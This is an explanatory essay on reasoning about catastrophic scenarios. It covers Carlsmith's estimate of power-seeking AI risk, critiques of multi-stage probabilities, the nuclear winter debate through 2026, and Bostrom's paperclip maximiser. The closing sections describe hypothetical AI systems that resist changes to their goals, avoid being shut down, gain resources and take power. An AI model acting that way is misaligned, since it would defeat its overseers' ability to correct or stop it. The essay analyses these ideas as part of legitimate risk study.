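| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
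| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that didn't fit all the premises. He warned readers not to put much weight on the numbers. When he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His best guess moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

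In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, but raising the first five probabilities slightly, to 74, 91, 46, 74 and 46%, would have been enough to reach 10%. A critic can just as easily get a much lower answer. Keeping his original probabilities but lowering the third to 10% gives 1.3%.

### Does splitting a claim lower the answer?

Some people suspect that any claim will look improbable if you split it into enough stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", and Carlsmith discusses several ways it could affect his estimate.

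People are often reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If a forecaster never gives a premise more than 90%, multiplying the probabilities gives at most about 35% for an argument with ten premises and 12% for one with twenty, however good the evidence is. The number of premises is partly up to the author. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, follows Carlsmith's argument closely but adds a separate claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

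People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true. Suppose that a river rises above five metres in one year out of ten and above six metres in one year out of twenty. Once it has passed five metres, it has an even chance of passing six. Someone still picturing the river at its ordinary level may put that chance at one in twenty, multiply it by one in ten, and get one in 200, which is a tenth of the right answer. Carlsmith has to make a similar effort for his fifth premise, imagining a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and people have failed to prevent it.

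Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts that his product is a lower bound for this reason. Tversky and Kahneman describe a related bias in which people who think in scenarios favour outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways. If a catastrophe could come about in three independent ways, each with a probability of 5%, the probability of at least one happening would be about 14%.

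The opposite objection is that a forecaster who judges the whole story at once will overlook how many things must happen for it to come true. A story with five links, each 80% likely given the ones before, has a probability of only 33%, but a reader who finds every link believable may estimate something closer to 80%. Carlsmith makes this point too, and adds that some events do require many things to be true.

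He tried to check his answer by rewriting the argument. With only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20%, he again got about 5%. He also reversed the premises to estimate how likely things were to go well, and got about 95%. However, he had deliberately made the numbers agree, and he admitted he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The agreement therefore shows that his probabilities are coherent, but not that splitting the argument had no effect on them.

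Both objections are about how people choose the numbers. The multiplication is correct as long as each probability assumes the earlier premises are true. A better check would be to have one group estimate the stages and another estimate the conclusion directly, and to reconcile their answers only after both had finished. Even if the product of the stages is biased, estimating each stage separately lets two people who disagree about the risk find out which premise they disagree about.

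Dividing an estimate into stages can't correct a bias that affects all of them. Carlsmith says that his friends and colleagues are heavily selected for being worried about AI. He also generally doubts visions of the future this specific, because he expects most to be wrong in ways that nobody discussed.

### When the argument for safety may be wrong

Scientists who study other catastrophes sometimes arrive at far smaller probabilities, such as one in a billion. In that case the possibility of a mistake in the argument can matter more than the number it produces. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula:

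P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A report can calculate only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe (X) if the argument for safety is sound (A). The real risk also depends on how likely the argument is to be flawed and how likely the catastrophe would be in that case.

Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only one chance in a thousand of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the catastrophe is still unlikely, so we put that at one in a thousand too. The formula then gives

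P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

One chance in a thousand is not a pessimistic figure for a flaw. Ord and his colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Mistakes can enter at different levels:

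- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and the rest expected metric ones.
- **Model.** In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.
- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the earth at 20 to 40 million years from the way it loses heat. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which produces heat inside the earth.

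An argument about particle colliders turned out to have such a flaw. Some people feared that collisions could create "strangelets", clumps of exotic matter that might convert the whole earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in space without destroying the moon or the stars we see. From this they calculated a risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year for the RHIC collider in New York State. The calculation has about 30 steps, so even if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

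RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005 that the earth's survival is weak evidence of safety. Even if disasters that destroy planets did happen, anyone looking at the evidence would be on a planet that had so far escaped them. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and found a risk below 10⁻¹² per year. The flaw in the physicists' safety argument had been harmless, but they could not have known this before someone found it.

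The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument about new physics is nearly reliable enough to support that figure as an overall risk. Mangano and Steven Giddings took a better approach in a 2008 paper, giving several arguments, each of which would still work if the previous one failed. Black holes should evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, and the cosmic-ray argument then rules out any danger. If they do neither, the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

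Ord and colleagues still thought this left too much risk. If society will accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, a disaster that kills 6.5 billion people must have a probability below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such safety argument in 10,000 is flawed, the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument.

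This is the weakest part of their case. The formula is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the probability of disaster given a flaw in the safety argument, which nobody knows how to estimate. Most flaws in a safety argument don't make the activity it assesses dangerous, just as a mistake in a proof that a bridge will stand doesn't usually make the bridge fall. If the probability of disaster given a flaw were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the report's estimate of one in a billion would be wrong only by a factor of two.

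"Probing the Improbable" deals with some other objections more successfully. Uncertainty about an argument could in principle lower the estimated risk as well as raise it, but when a report says one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. The paper also applies the formula to itself. Even if there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and reports should be taken at face value, the remaining 10% raises the estimated risk in the example to about one in ten million. An estimate like Carlsmith's 5% is different, because a flaw in his argument could move it a long way in either direction.

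### Hansson's symmetry tests

Ord and his colleagues argue that we can still act even though no argument can completely rule out a catastrophe. Dropping a pencil might somehow end the world, but so might not dropping it, and since nobody knows of a mechanism in either case, the two possibilities cancel out.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson turned this kind of answer into a method. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, considered debates about nanotechnology, where both sides appealed to machines that nobody knew how to build. He calls it a mere possibility argument when someone concludes that we should or shouldn't do A just because A *can* lead to B. Such arguments are easy to invent, since almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war. He proposed two tests, later known as symmetry tests:

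- **Alternative effects.** Could A just as well lead to something that counts at least as strongly the other way? Insect-sized flying robots could carry out attacks, but they could also gather intelligence that makes war less likely.
- **Alternative causes.** Could B, or something at least as important, just as well happen without A? Critics said that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor, but any useful new technology could do that.

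An argument that fails either test gives us no reason to prefer one option to the other. The tests also apply to hoped-for benefits. Supporters said that nanotechnology could make it cheap to turn seawater into fresh water. Until someone outlines how it would do so, biotechnology might just as well provide the solution, so the claim gives us no reason to favour nanotechnology.

Some arguments from mere possibility succeed. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to think that it is, but he should listen. Pulling the trigger offers no benefit that could outweigh his death, and he runs no comparable risk if he puts the pistol down.

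The tests resemble the opposed pairs of thought experiments discussed earlier, where a second story with the opposite result shows that something is wrong with at least one of them. Here, though, both stories can be possible, and the second only means that we shouldn't act on the first alone. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, considers symmetry arguments weak and preliminary, since more detailed reasoning will replace them. For example, someone can object that terrorists could use the flying robots, and someone else can reply that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. The two sides then need to know what such robots can do and who could get them.

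### Possibilities verified and not yet ruled out

The word "possible" can also mean different things. Gregor Betz, a philosopher who has written mostly about climate forecasts, compares each scenario with our background knowledge, everything we currently think we know about the subject. A scenario is a *verified* possibility if someone has shown that it is consistent with this knowledge, and *falsified* if someone has shown that it is inconsistent. Many scenarios are neither, because nobody has shown whether they are consistent.

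Verifying a scenario requires much more than showing that it is internally consistent. The assumptions behind RCP8.5 fit together, but the scenario may need more coal than some experts think people can ever extract. If we knew their low estimates were right, we could rule out RCP8.5. But other estimates are higher, so the objection only makes the scenario doubtful.

Running a scenario through a climate model doesn't automatically verify it either. Climate models include idealisations, so some of their assumptions are inconsistent with what we know, and Betz says that we need a further argument before treating their results as verified possibilities. *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models* disputes the broader claim that such models can show only what is possible. It accepts that the models are imperfect, but argues that this is at most a reason to decide case by case whether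 to use probabilities, not to reject them altogether.

Policymakers could consider only scenarios that scientists have verified as possible, a policy that Betz calls modal inductivism, but they would then ignore any disaster that scientists don't yet understand well enough to verify. Or they could consider every scenario that nobody has falsified, which he calls modal falsificationism. As Curry (2010) reports, Betz accused the IPCC of choosing its scenarios in a way that violates the precautionary principle. In *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?*, he preferred falsificationism. Because climate scientists could not find a robust upper limit for future warming, he argued for cutting emissions even more drastically than people were proposing.

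Betz later tried to avoid the choice by distinguishing several kinds of possibility. Scientists can then tell a government, for example, that three metres of sea-level rise is a verified possibility and that nobody has ruled out five. A government that hears only "up to five metres is possible" can't tell how much evidence there is for the last two metres.

### Acting without a probability

Many people think that a severe enough outcome justifies action even if nobody can give its probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends a moderate form of this view, that we should take a risk seriously on weaker evidence when more is at stake. Its examples include the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers had warned against the launch although they had no large statistical trials to rely on. The paper argues that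 because doing nothing is also a choice, we have to work with rough and contested expert judgements when we have nothing better.

Under a more radical rule, maximin, we ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This gives the right answer about the pistol, but it has trouble with most real decisions, because the precaution may have a terrible worst case too. Suppose a government considers spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the earth. Nobody can rule out that spraying would ruin harvests on several continents, or that warming would do so if the government doesn't spray. Drastic emissions cuts have the same problem if we count every harm that nobody has ruled out, including economic collapse and war.

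The choice of which outcomes to count as possible can therefore affect the decision as much as the rule we then apply, as Betz notes, citing Hansson. Maximin is also based only on the worst case, so following it would mean giving up any benefit, however large and certain, to make a remote disaster slightly less bad.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that we use maximin only under certain conditions. We must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and risk unacceptable outcomes if we choose otherwise. The threats we consider must also be realistic. These conditions make the rule much more sensible, but people who disagree about a policy will often disagree about whether they hold. An economist who expects a technology to end poverty won't agree that its benefits matter little. It is also hard to judge whether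 a threat is realistic without a rough idea of its probability.

A rule that uses probabilities can also go wrong if the stakes are high enough. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic to kill 10²⁰ people if you refuse. If you give his claim even one chance in 10¹⁵, refusing leads to an average of 100,000 deaths, so you should apparently hand it over. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that this objection is not relevant to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim for AI are far from tiny. This is reasonable, but it makes the precautionary argument depend on estimates such as Carlsmith's. To persuade a critic who thinks the risk is one in a billion, a defender of precaution has to go back to the individual premises.

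## Nuclear winter: a scenario revised over four decades

Few scenario arguments have had as much scientific attention as nuclear winter. It has seven premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

| Premise | What evidence bears on it |
| --- | --- |
| 1. A nuclear war breaks out and bombs hit cities | Arsenals and military plans, but how leaders would act is guesswork |
| 2. The cities burn | Hiroshima, Hamburg and Dresden had firestorms, but Nagasaki did not |
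| 3. The fires produce a lot of soot | Estimates of what buildings contain, and measurements of other fires |
| 4. The soot reaches the stratosphere | Smoke from wildfires and oil fires, and computer models of plumes |
| 5. The earth cools | Volcanic eruptions, the seasons and climate models |
| 6. Harvests fail | Crop models, and bad harvests after large eruptions |
| 7. People starve | Figures on food stocks and trade, but how governments would share food is guesswork |

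Anyone who wants a probability has to multiply all seven, but most researchers assume the war happens and study what would follow. Robock (2010) admits in *Nuclear winter* that nobody can test the whole theory in the real world, and tests its parts against events like those in the table.

The fourth premise matters most. In the troposphere, the lowest 10 to 17 kilometres of the atmosphere, rain washes smoke out within days or weeks. The stratosphere above it has no rain, so smoke can stay there for years. Black soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which can carry the soot higher.

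Part of the dispute is over what "nuclear winter" means. *Public health and nuclear winter* gives a strict definition, in which cooling is so severe that summer has winter temperatures, and a wider one that includes milder cooling, less rain and damage to the ozone layer. Some wars would therefore cause a nuclear winter only under the wider definition.

### The first calculations

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks contributed to a special issue of the journal *Ambio*. Its writers all assumed the same war, with 14,741 warheads and a total yield of 5,742 megatons. (A megaton is the energy of a million tonnes of TNT.) According to Physics Today, Crutzen and Birks were the first to quantify the effect of the smoke. They assumed that a million square kilometres of forest would burn, about twice the area of France. They expected the smoke to cut noon sunlight by a factor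 of at least two and possibly more than a hundred, according to a passage reproduced on AZ Quotes.

The argument about forest fires weakened in 1985, when Richard Small and Brian Bush estimated that attacks on rural targets would burn only a tenth to a hundredth of the fuel that earlier studies had assumed. But the case for nuclear winter no longer depended on forests by then, because Turco, Toon and colleagues had added burning cities, which hold far more fuel per square metre, in *Nuclear winter* (1983). In many of their simulated wars of several thousand megatons, sunlight fell to a few percent of normal and land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25°C. They also estimated that 100 megatons would be enough to cause months of frost in a northern summer, and doubted that humanity would survive a full-scale war.

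Their one-dimensional climate model followed a single column of air over land, so it could not include winds bringing warmth from the oceans. They knew that the oceans would soften the cooling and called their results necessarily imprecise. In the language of thought experiments, leaving out the oceans was not a harmless idealisation.

Carl Sagan, the astronomer in the group, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that governments had to cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size at the time, below the level at which a war could cause a climatic catastrophe (Sagan, 1983). He put this threshold very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads, when the world had tens of thousands.

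Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider answered in the same journal in 1986, using a three-dimensional model with winds, seasons and oceans that released heat. Summer temperatures over the northern continents fell by about 10°C in their model, compared with up to about 35°C in the first calculations. They said this was more like a nuclear fall than a nuclear winter. They no longer saw a real potential for human extinction or a plausible threshold for severe effects. But they still thought the effects could be serious, since a much smaller drop in July can ruin a rice or wheat crop.

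Turco's group did not think this refuted them. They wrote in *Climate and Smoke* (1990) that several international assessments had reaffirmed the basic physics. They were right about the physics, but the threshold and the fear of extinction had lost most of their support.

### Smoke over Kuwait

In January 1991, when Iraq threatened to burn Kuwait's oil wells, Sagan and others warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in South Asia. Iraqi troops then set fire to more than 600 wells, and crews capped the last one in November. It was dark at noon near the wells, and the Gulf region cooled by several degrees. But most of the smoke stayed within about five kilometres of the ground, and little reached the stratosphere. The smoke did not disrupt Asia's harvests, and Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes.

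Critics saw this as a failed test of the theory. Its defenders replied that hundreds of separate burning wells are a poor comparison for a burning city. In a firestorm, many fires merge into a single column of hot air that draws in wind from all sides and can carry smoke much higher than a row of burning wells can.

The defenders are right about the difference, but Sagan knew the wells were separate when he made the forecast. He expected sunlight to lift the smoke from any starting height. The Kuwait fires are good evidence against that idea for smoke that starts low, where rain and mixing can remove it before it rises, but they are not evidence about smoke that starts at ten kilometres or more.

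Wildfires in British Columbia provided such evidence in 2017. They sent smoke to an altitude of about 12 kilometres, and over the next two months the sun's heat lifted it to 23. Russell Seitz, a critic of the theory since the 1980s, accepted the observation but stressed that smoke rarely gets that high, whereas the 1983 study had treated such heights as normal (Seitz 2019, discussing *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere*).

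### Smaller wars

By the 2000s the superpowers had dismantled most of their warheads, but India and Pakistan had built their own. Robock, Toon and their colleagues therefore studied a war in which each side drops 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs on the other's cities. They estimated that the fires would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper troposphere.

*Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007) found less cooling than the simulations of the 1980s, but the cooling lasted longer because the subtropical sun heated the smoke and lifted it high into the stratosphere. Later work by the same researchers, summarised in *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020), put the cooling at 1.25°C for several years and 0.5°C for over a decade. The bombs in the modelled regional war have a combined yield of 1.5 megatons, far below the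 100 megatons in the 1983 scenario.

A rough calculation helps explain why such a small war could matter. If *m* grams of soot hang above every square metre, the share of sunlight that gets through is e^(−km), where *k* measures how strongly the soot absorbs light. Suppose *k* is 5 square metres per gram and the soot spreads evenly around the world. Then 5 million tonnes block about 5% of the sunlight, 150 million tonnes block 77%, and 300 million tonnes block 95%. The first few million tonnes block the most light per tonne, because they leave less light for additional soot to absorb.

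In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014), Mills, Toon and colleagues repeated the study with a more complete climate model. They calculated that the soot in the stratosphere would take 8.7 years to fall to 37% of its starting amount, and that populated areas would lose 20 to 50% of their ozone. In *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (2019), Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues simulated a war that produced 150 million tonnes of soot. In both climate models they used, the world cooled by more than 8°C, which is a nuclear winter in the strict sense.

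### The fire in the suburb

All these studies began with soot already high in the air. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos took the same war between India and Pakistan and simulated the fire itself. When they put 5 million tonnes of soot at a height of 9 to 13 kilometres, their climate model showed about as much cooling as the earlier studies had. But their simulated fires produced only 3.7 million tonnes, and nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain soon removed it. This soot caused much less cooling, and its effect on global temperature was detectable only for the first five years.

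Both groups therefore accept the step from high soot to a colder earth. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, traces their disagreement to the fires. Reisner's group did not want to choose a foreign city as a target, since they work at a weapons laboratory, so they burned a suburb of Atlanta. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected that the suburb held too little fuel to start a firestorm. Estimates of the fuel per square metre vary enormously:

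| Place | Fuel (kg per square metre) |
| --- | --- |
| Atlanta suburb, area hit hardest, as Robock's group calculated it | 1.4 |
| Atlanta suburb, whole simulated area | 9.1 |
| Forest debris in Redfern's simulations | 13 |
| Minimum for a firestorm, from wartime experience | 40 |
| Hamburg in 1943, by block | 120–470 |
| The 50 leading targets in India and Pakistan, as Toon's group estimated them | 126–945 |

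Even the wartime figures are uncertain. A 1986 simulation of the Hamburg firestorm used only 26 kilograms of fuel per square metre, below the supposed minimum for a firestorm.

Five million tonnes of soot requires a lot of fuel. Toon's group assumed that each bomb burns 13 square kilometres and that rain removes 20% of the soot as it rises. For 5 million tonnes to remain, the fires must produce 6.25 million tonnes from 1,300 square kilometres, or 4.8 kilograms per square metre. If 2% of the fuel turns into soot, 240 kilograms must burn on every square metre. That is possible in the densest districts of Toon's estimate but not in the suburb.

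Robock's group also objected that the Los Alamos simulation covered only 40 minutes, while the fires in Hiroshima and Hamburg lasted for hours, and that it used dry air. In moist air, water vapour condenses in the rising smoke and releases heat, which drives the smoke higher.

In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner and his colleagues conceded that their simulation had not produced a firestorm and that the effect of moisture needed more research. They argued that the early part of the fire produces most of the soot that can rise high, and that concrete buildings, which are common in Indian and Pakistani cities, make a firestorm unlikely. They also reran the simulation with more fuel. Hess reports that 40 kilograms per square metre produced about twice as much soot as before, and 720 kilograms only about six times as much, because the fire ran short of oxygen.

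Reisner's group had also assumed that all the burned fuel turns into soot, which they thought exaggerated the amount by a factor of 10 to 100. Correcting for this reduces the soot from the fire with the most fuel from about 22 million tonnes to between 0.2 and 2.2 million. By their estimate, this war would still produce well under 5 million tonnes even with dense cities, before accounting for how high the soot rises.

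Later work has favoured Robock's view of moisture. Redfern and colleagues burned a patch of forest debris under different weather conditions and found that moisture lifted the smoke higher than any other factor they varied, while wind kept it lower. In 2022 Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps concluded that smoke from a firestorm needs the heat of condensing water to reach the stratosphere, so dry simulations can't rule out smoke getting that high. But the clouds that lift the smoke also produce rain, and nobody knows how much soot the rain would remove.

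A third group, at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, combined a model of individual fires with a model of the global climate in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). In the simulations, the earth cooled by 1 to 1.5°C if the bombs hit dense city districts, and little or not at all if they hit suburbs, according to ZME Science. The earlier results therefore look less contradictory, because they came from fires in different places.

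### From cooling to famine

In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues fed the results for different amounts of soot into models of crops and fisheries. They estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people and a war between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) presents these figures alongside the milder results from Los Alamos.

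Xia's group estimated that a war with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, producing 5 million tonnes of soot, would cause about 255 million deaths from hunger. Their estimate passed 2 billion only with 37 million tonnes of soot, from 250 bombs of 100 kilotons each, more than six times as powerful as Hiroshima's.

Xia's group also assumed that international food trade would stop and that farmers would not switch to hardier crops. These assumptions are reasonable for a very bad case, but a government can change those conditions after the war, unlike the amount of soot in the stratosphere. The death toll is therefore partly a forecast of how people would behave, which evidence about the atmosphere does little to support.

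### Did politics shape the claims?

The 1983 study started what Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) calls a fierce debate among scientists and policymakers. Some of the debate was about motives, and a letter in The Scientist's *Nuclear Winter Hysterics* accused Crutzen and Birks of writing a popularised study to support the movement against nuclear weapons. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) criticised the publicity. Sagan had described the findings in the Sunday magazine *Parade* and at a press-friendly conference in the autumn of 1983, weeks before *Science* published the paper on 23 December.

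The group could answer that about a hundred scientists had examined the work at a closed meeting that April. They had also tested their method on past volcanic eruptions. Sagan (1983) reports in *Nuclear Winter*, his *Parade* article, that the cooling they calculated, usually a fraction of a degree, agreed with measurements. This tested only part of the method, because volcanic particles mostly reflect sunlight, while soot absorbs it. Anyone who believed the calculation also had a good reason to call for smaller arsenals, whatever they had thought of them before.

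The charge is partly fair about what was emphasised, because the threshold and the possible end of humanity were the claims most useful to a campaign for disarmament and have held up least well. It gives little reason to doubt the physics, which other groups checked. Suspicion about motives applies to both sides. A weapons laboratory has an interest in finding that nuclear war would not ruin the climate, yet Los Alamos confirmed that soot high in the atmosphere would cause cooling, and Livermore found substantial cooling when dense cities burned.

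### The assessment of 2025

The US Congress asked for an independent review, and a National Academies committee of scientists published it in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee judged how well scientists understand each link in the chain from the bombs to their effects on society. It did no modelling of its own and did not estimate how much cooling any particular war would cause.

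The climate's response is the best-supported link in the scenario. The committee called knowledge of climate dynamics "relatively robust", though it wanted better data on the size and composition of smoke particles. It found that much less is understood about how a war would unfold, how cities would burn, how ecosystems would react to sudden cooling and what people would do. The committee thought that atmospheric models can largely simulate how high a smoke plume rises, but that models of the fire underneath are often inadequate. It warned that different reasonable assumptions about the smoke can lead to vastly different predicted outcomes for the same war.

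The committee also questioned the wars that earlier studies had assumed. Some studies had countries firing their whole arsenals, but the committee thought it more plausible that they would fire about 50%, and it expected military planners to choose mostly targets outside cities. It proposed that future studies model wars with 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, as well as a single detonation. Xia's group got its 150 million tonnes of soot from 4,400 warheads. The committee stressed that a real war could be much larger or smaller than its examples.

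The National Academies recommended that research groups run the same cases through different models, as climate scientists do with emissions scenarios. Many studies still assume an amount of soot rather than modelling the war and fires that would produce it. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), for example, uses simulations that begin with 5 or 150 million tonnes of soot.

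### From a threshold to a range

In 1983 Sagan could present nuclear winter as setting a limit that arsenals must not exceed. Researchers now describe a range of outcomes, from almost no cooling to a collapse of farming in much of the world, and the number of warheads alone does not determine the outcome. A hundred bombs on dense, flammable districts in humid weather could cool the climate more than several hundred on missile silos and airfields.

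All versions of the argument were internally consistent, and nobody found contradictory assumptions in them, as critics did in Aristotle's rule about falling stones. The 1986 revision concerned internal validity, because adding oceans and winds to the model changed how much cooling followed from the same smoke. Since 2018 the main dispute has been about external validity. Both sides get similar cooling from enough soot at the right height, but they disagree about whether fires in real cities would send that much soot that high.

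This disagreement is easier to investigate than the original one. Researchers can survey what buildings in Karachi or Mumbai contain, burn samples of modern materials, measure how much soot they give off, and track smoke from large wildfires, though they can't learn this way whether leaders would target cities. Hess argues that disarmament advocates should assume the worst case until the fires are better understood. That may be sensible when millions of lives are at stake, but it doesn't make the worst case more likely.

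The United Nations has begun its own review, its first broad study of the subject since 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted to create a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. According to UNA-UK, 144 countries supported the resolution, while Britain, France and Russia voted against it. The panel's 21 members include Manvendra Dubey, who helped to write the reply to Robock. New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact* describes him as a scientist at Los Alamos. Another member, Tomonaga, survived the atomic bombings. According to Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*, he said at the launch that he hoped to show through science that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes the panel's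 consultation with governments and experts in New York in April 2026. The panel is due to report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

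## The paperclip maximiser and the charge that it contradicts itself

Critics of nuclear winter never found a contradiction in its assumptions, but several critics say they have found one in the story of the paperclip maximiser, an extremely intelligent machine that turns the earth into paperclips. It began as a thought experiment about what an artificial mind could want. People also use it as a scenario argument to show that advanced AI is likely to be dangerous, and some objections work against only one of these uses.

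### Bostrom's case

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Its designers could give it the goal of serving humanity. But he thinks it "perfectly possible" for its only goal to be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as it can, and for it to resist any attempt to change that goal. This could happen if a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing its goals. The machine would then turn first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

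In Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the machine manages a factory and has the goal of making as many paperclips as it can. Bostrom adds that an upper limit might not help. If the goal is exactly one million paperclips, the machine can never be completely certain it has counted correctly, so it may keep using resources to check.

*Paperclip maximizer*, an entry that Yudkowsky and others edit on the forum LessWrong, gives a more exact definition. The machine always chooses the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips, and it values each paperclip in proportion to how long it lasts. A thousand paperclips that last an hour are therefore worth as much to it as 3.6 million that last a second. It can use people's atoms for something else even though it doesn't hate them.

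### Four premises

The argument has four premises. Someone who tells the story as a thought experiment needs only weak versions of them, while a forecaster needs much stronger ones:

| Premise | Thought experiment | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. High intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal | A superintelligence *could* want only paperclips | Greater intelligence *usually won't* correct a harmful goal |
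| 2. Most final goals give an agent reason to gain resources and resist change | Wanting paperclips gives it such a reason | The goals of real systems *probably* do too, strongly enough to matter |
| 3. The system gains enough power to get its way | It *could* | It *probably* would, even if people resisted |
| 4. Its goal leaves out what people value | The story stipulates this | Developers will *probably* fail to prevent this |

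Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the first premise the orthogonality thesis, after the perpendicular axes of a graph. With intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, the thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Chess programs, for example, range from weak to superhuman, but all have the goal of winning. "More or less" allows for exceptions such as a machine whose goal is to become stupid, since it would not stay intelligent for long. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares the thesis to David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent.

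The thesis concerns what is possible in principle. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) stresses that Bostrom claims only that a superintelligence *could* have a stable, overriding final goal. We can't infer from this how likely a superintelligence is to have one.

The second premise is the instrumental convergence thesis. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a step towards it. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental ones, including survival, self-improvement and more resources. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the version by Stuart Russell, another computer scientist: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

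An agent also has reason to protect its final goal. Suppose the machine expects to make a billion paperclips if it keeps its goal, and a million if it changes its goal to protecting forests. Its goal is still to make paperclips when it decides, so it judges both options by that goal and keeps it. Bostrom first used this reasoning to reassure people, because it implies that a machine that starts out friendly will not choose to become hostile.

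For the third premise, Bostrom suggested that a machine might go from roughly human intelligence to superintelligence within days and so have no rivals. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* adds that a less intelligent system might be enough if society had already automated most things.

The fourth premise can also hold when the goal is sensible. A machine whose only goal is to eliminate cancer could achieve it by killing everyone who might get the disease.

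### A bad instruction or a failure of training

People give two accounts of where the machine's goal comes from. In one, someone tells the machine to make paperclips, and it does exactly that. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that he couldn't eat. AI researchers call it an outer alignment failure, because the developers chose the wrong goal.

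On the other reading, nobody asks for paperclips. The developers train the machine to do something useful, but it acquires a different goal that leads to the right behaviour during training. AI researchers call this an inner alignment failure. Similarly, evolution favoured people who had many descendants, but it gave them a desire for sex, which they can now satisfy while using contraception.

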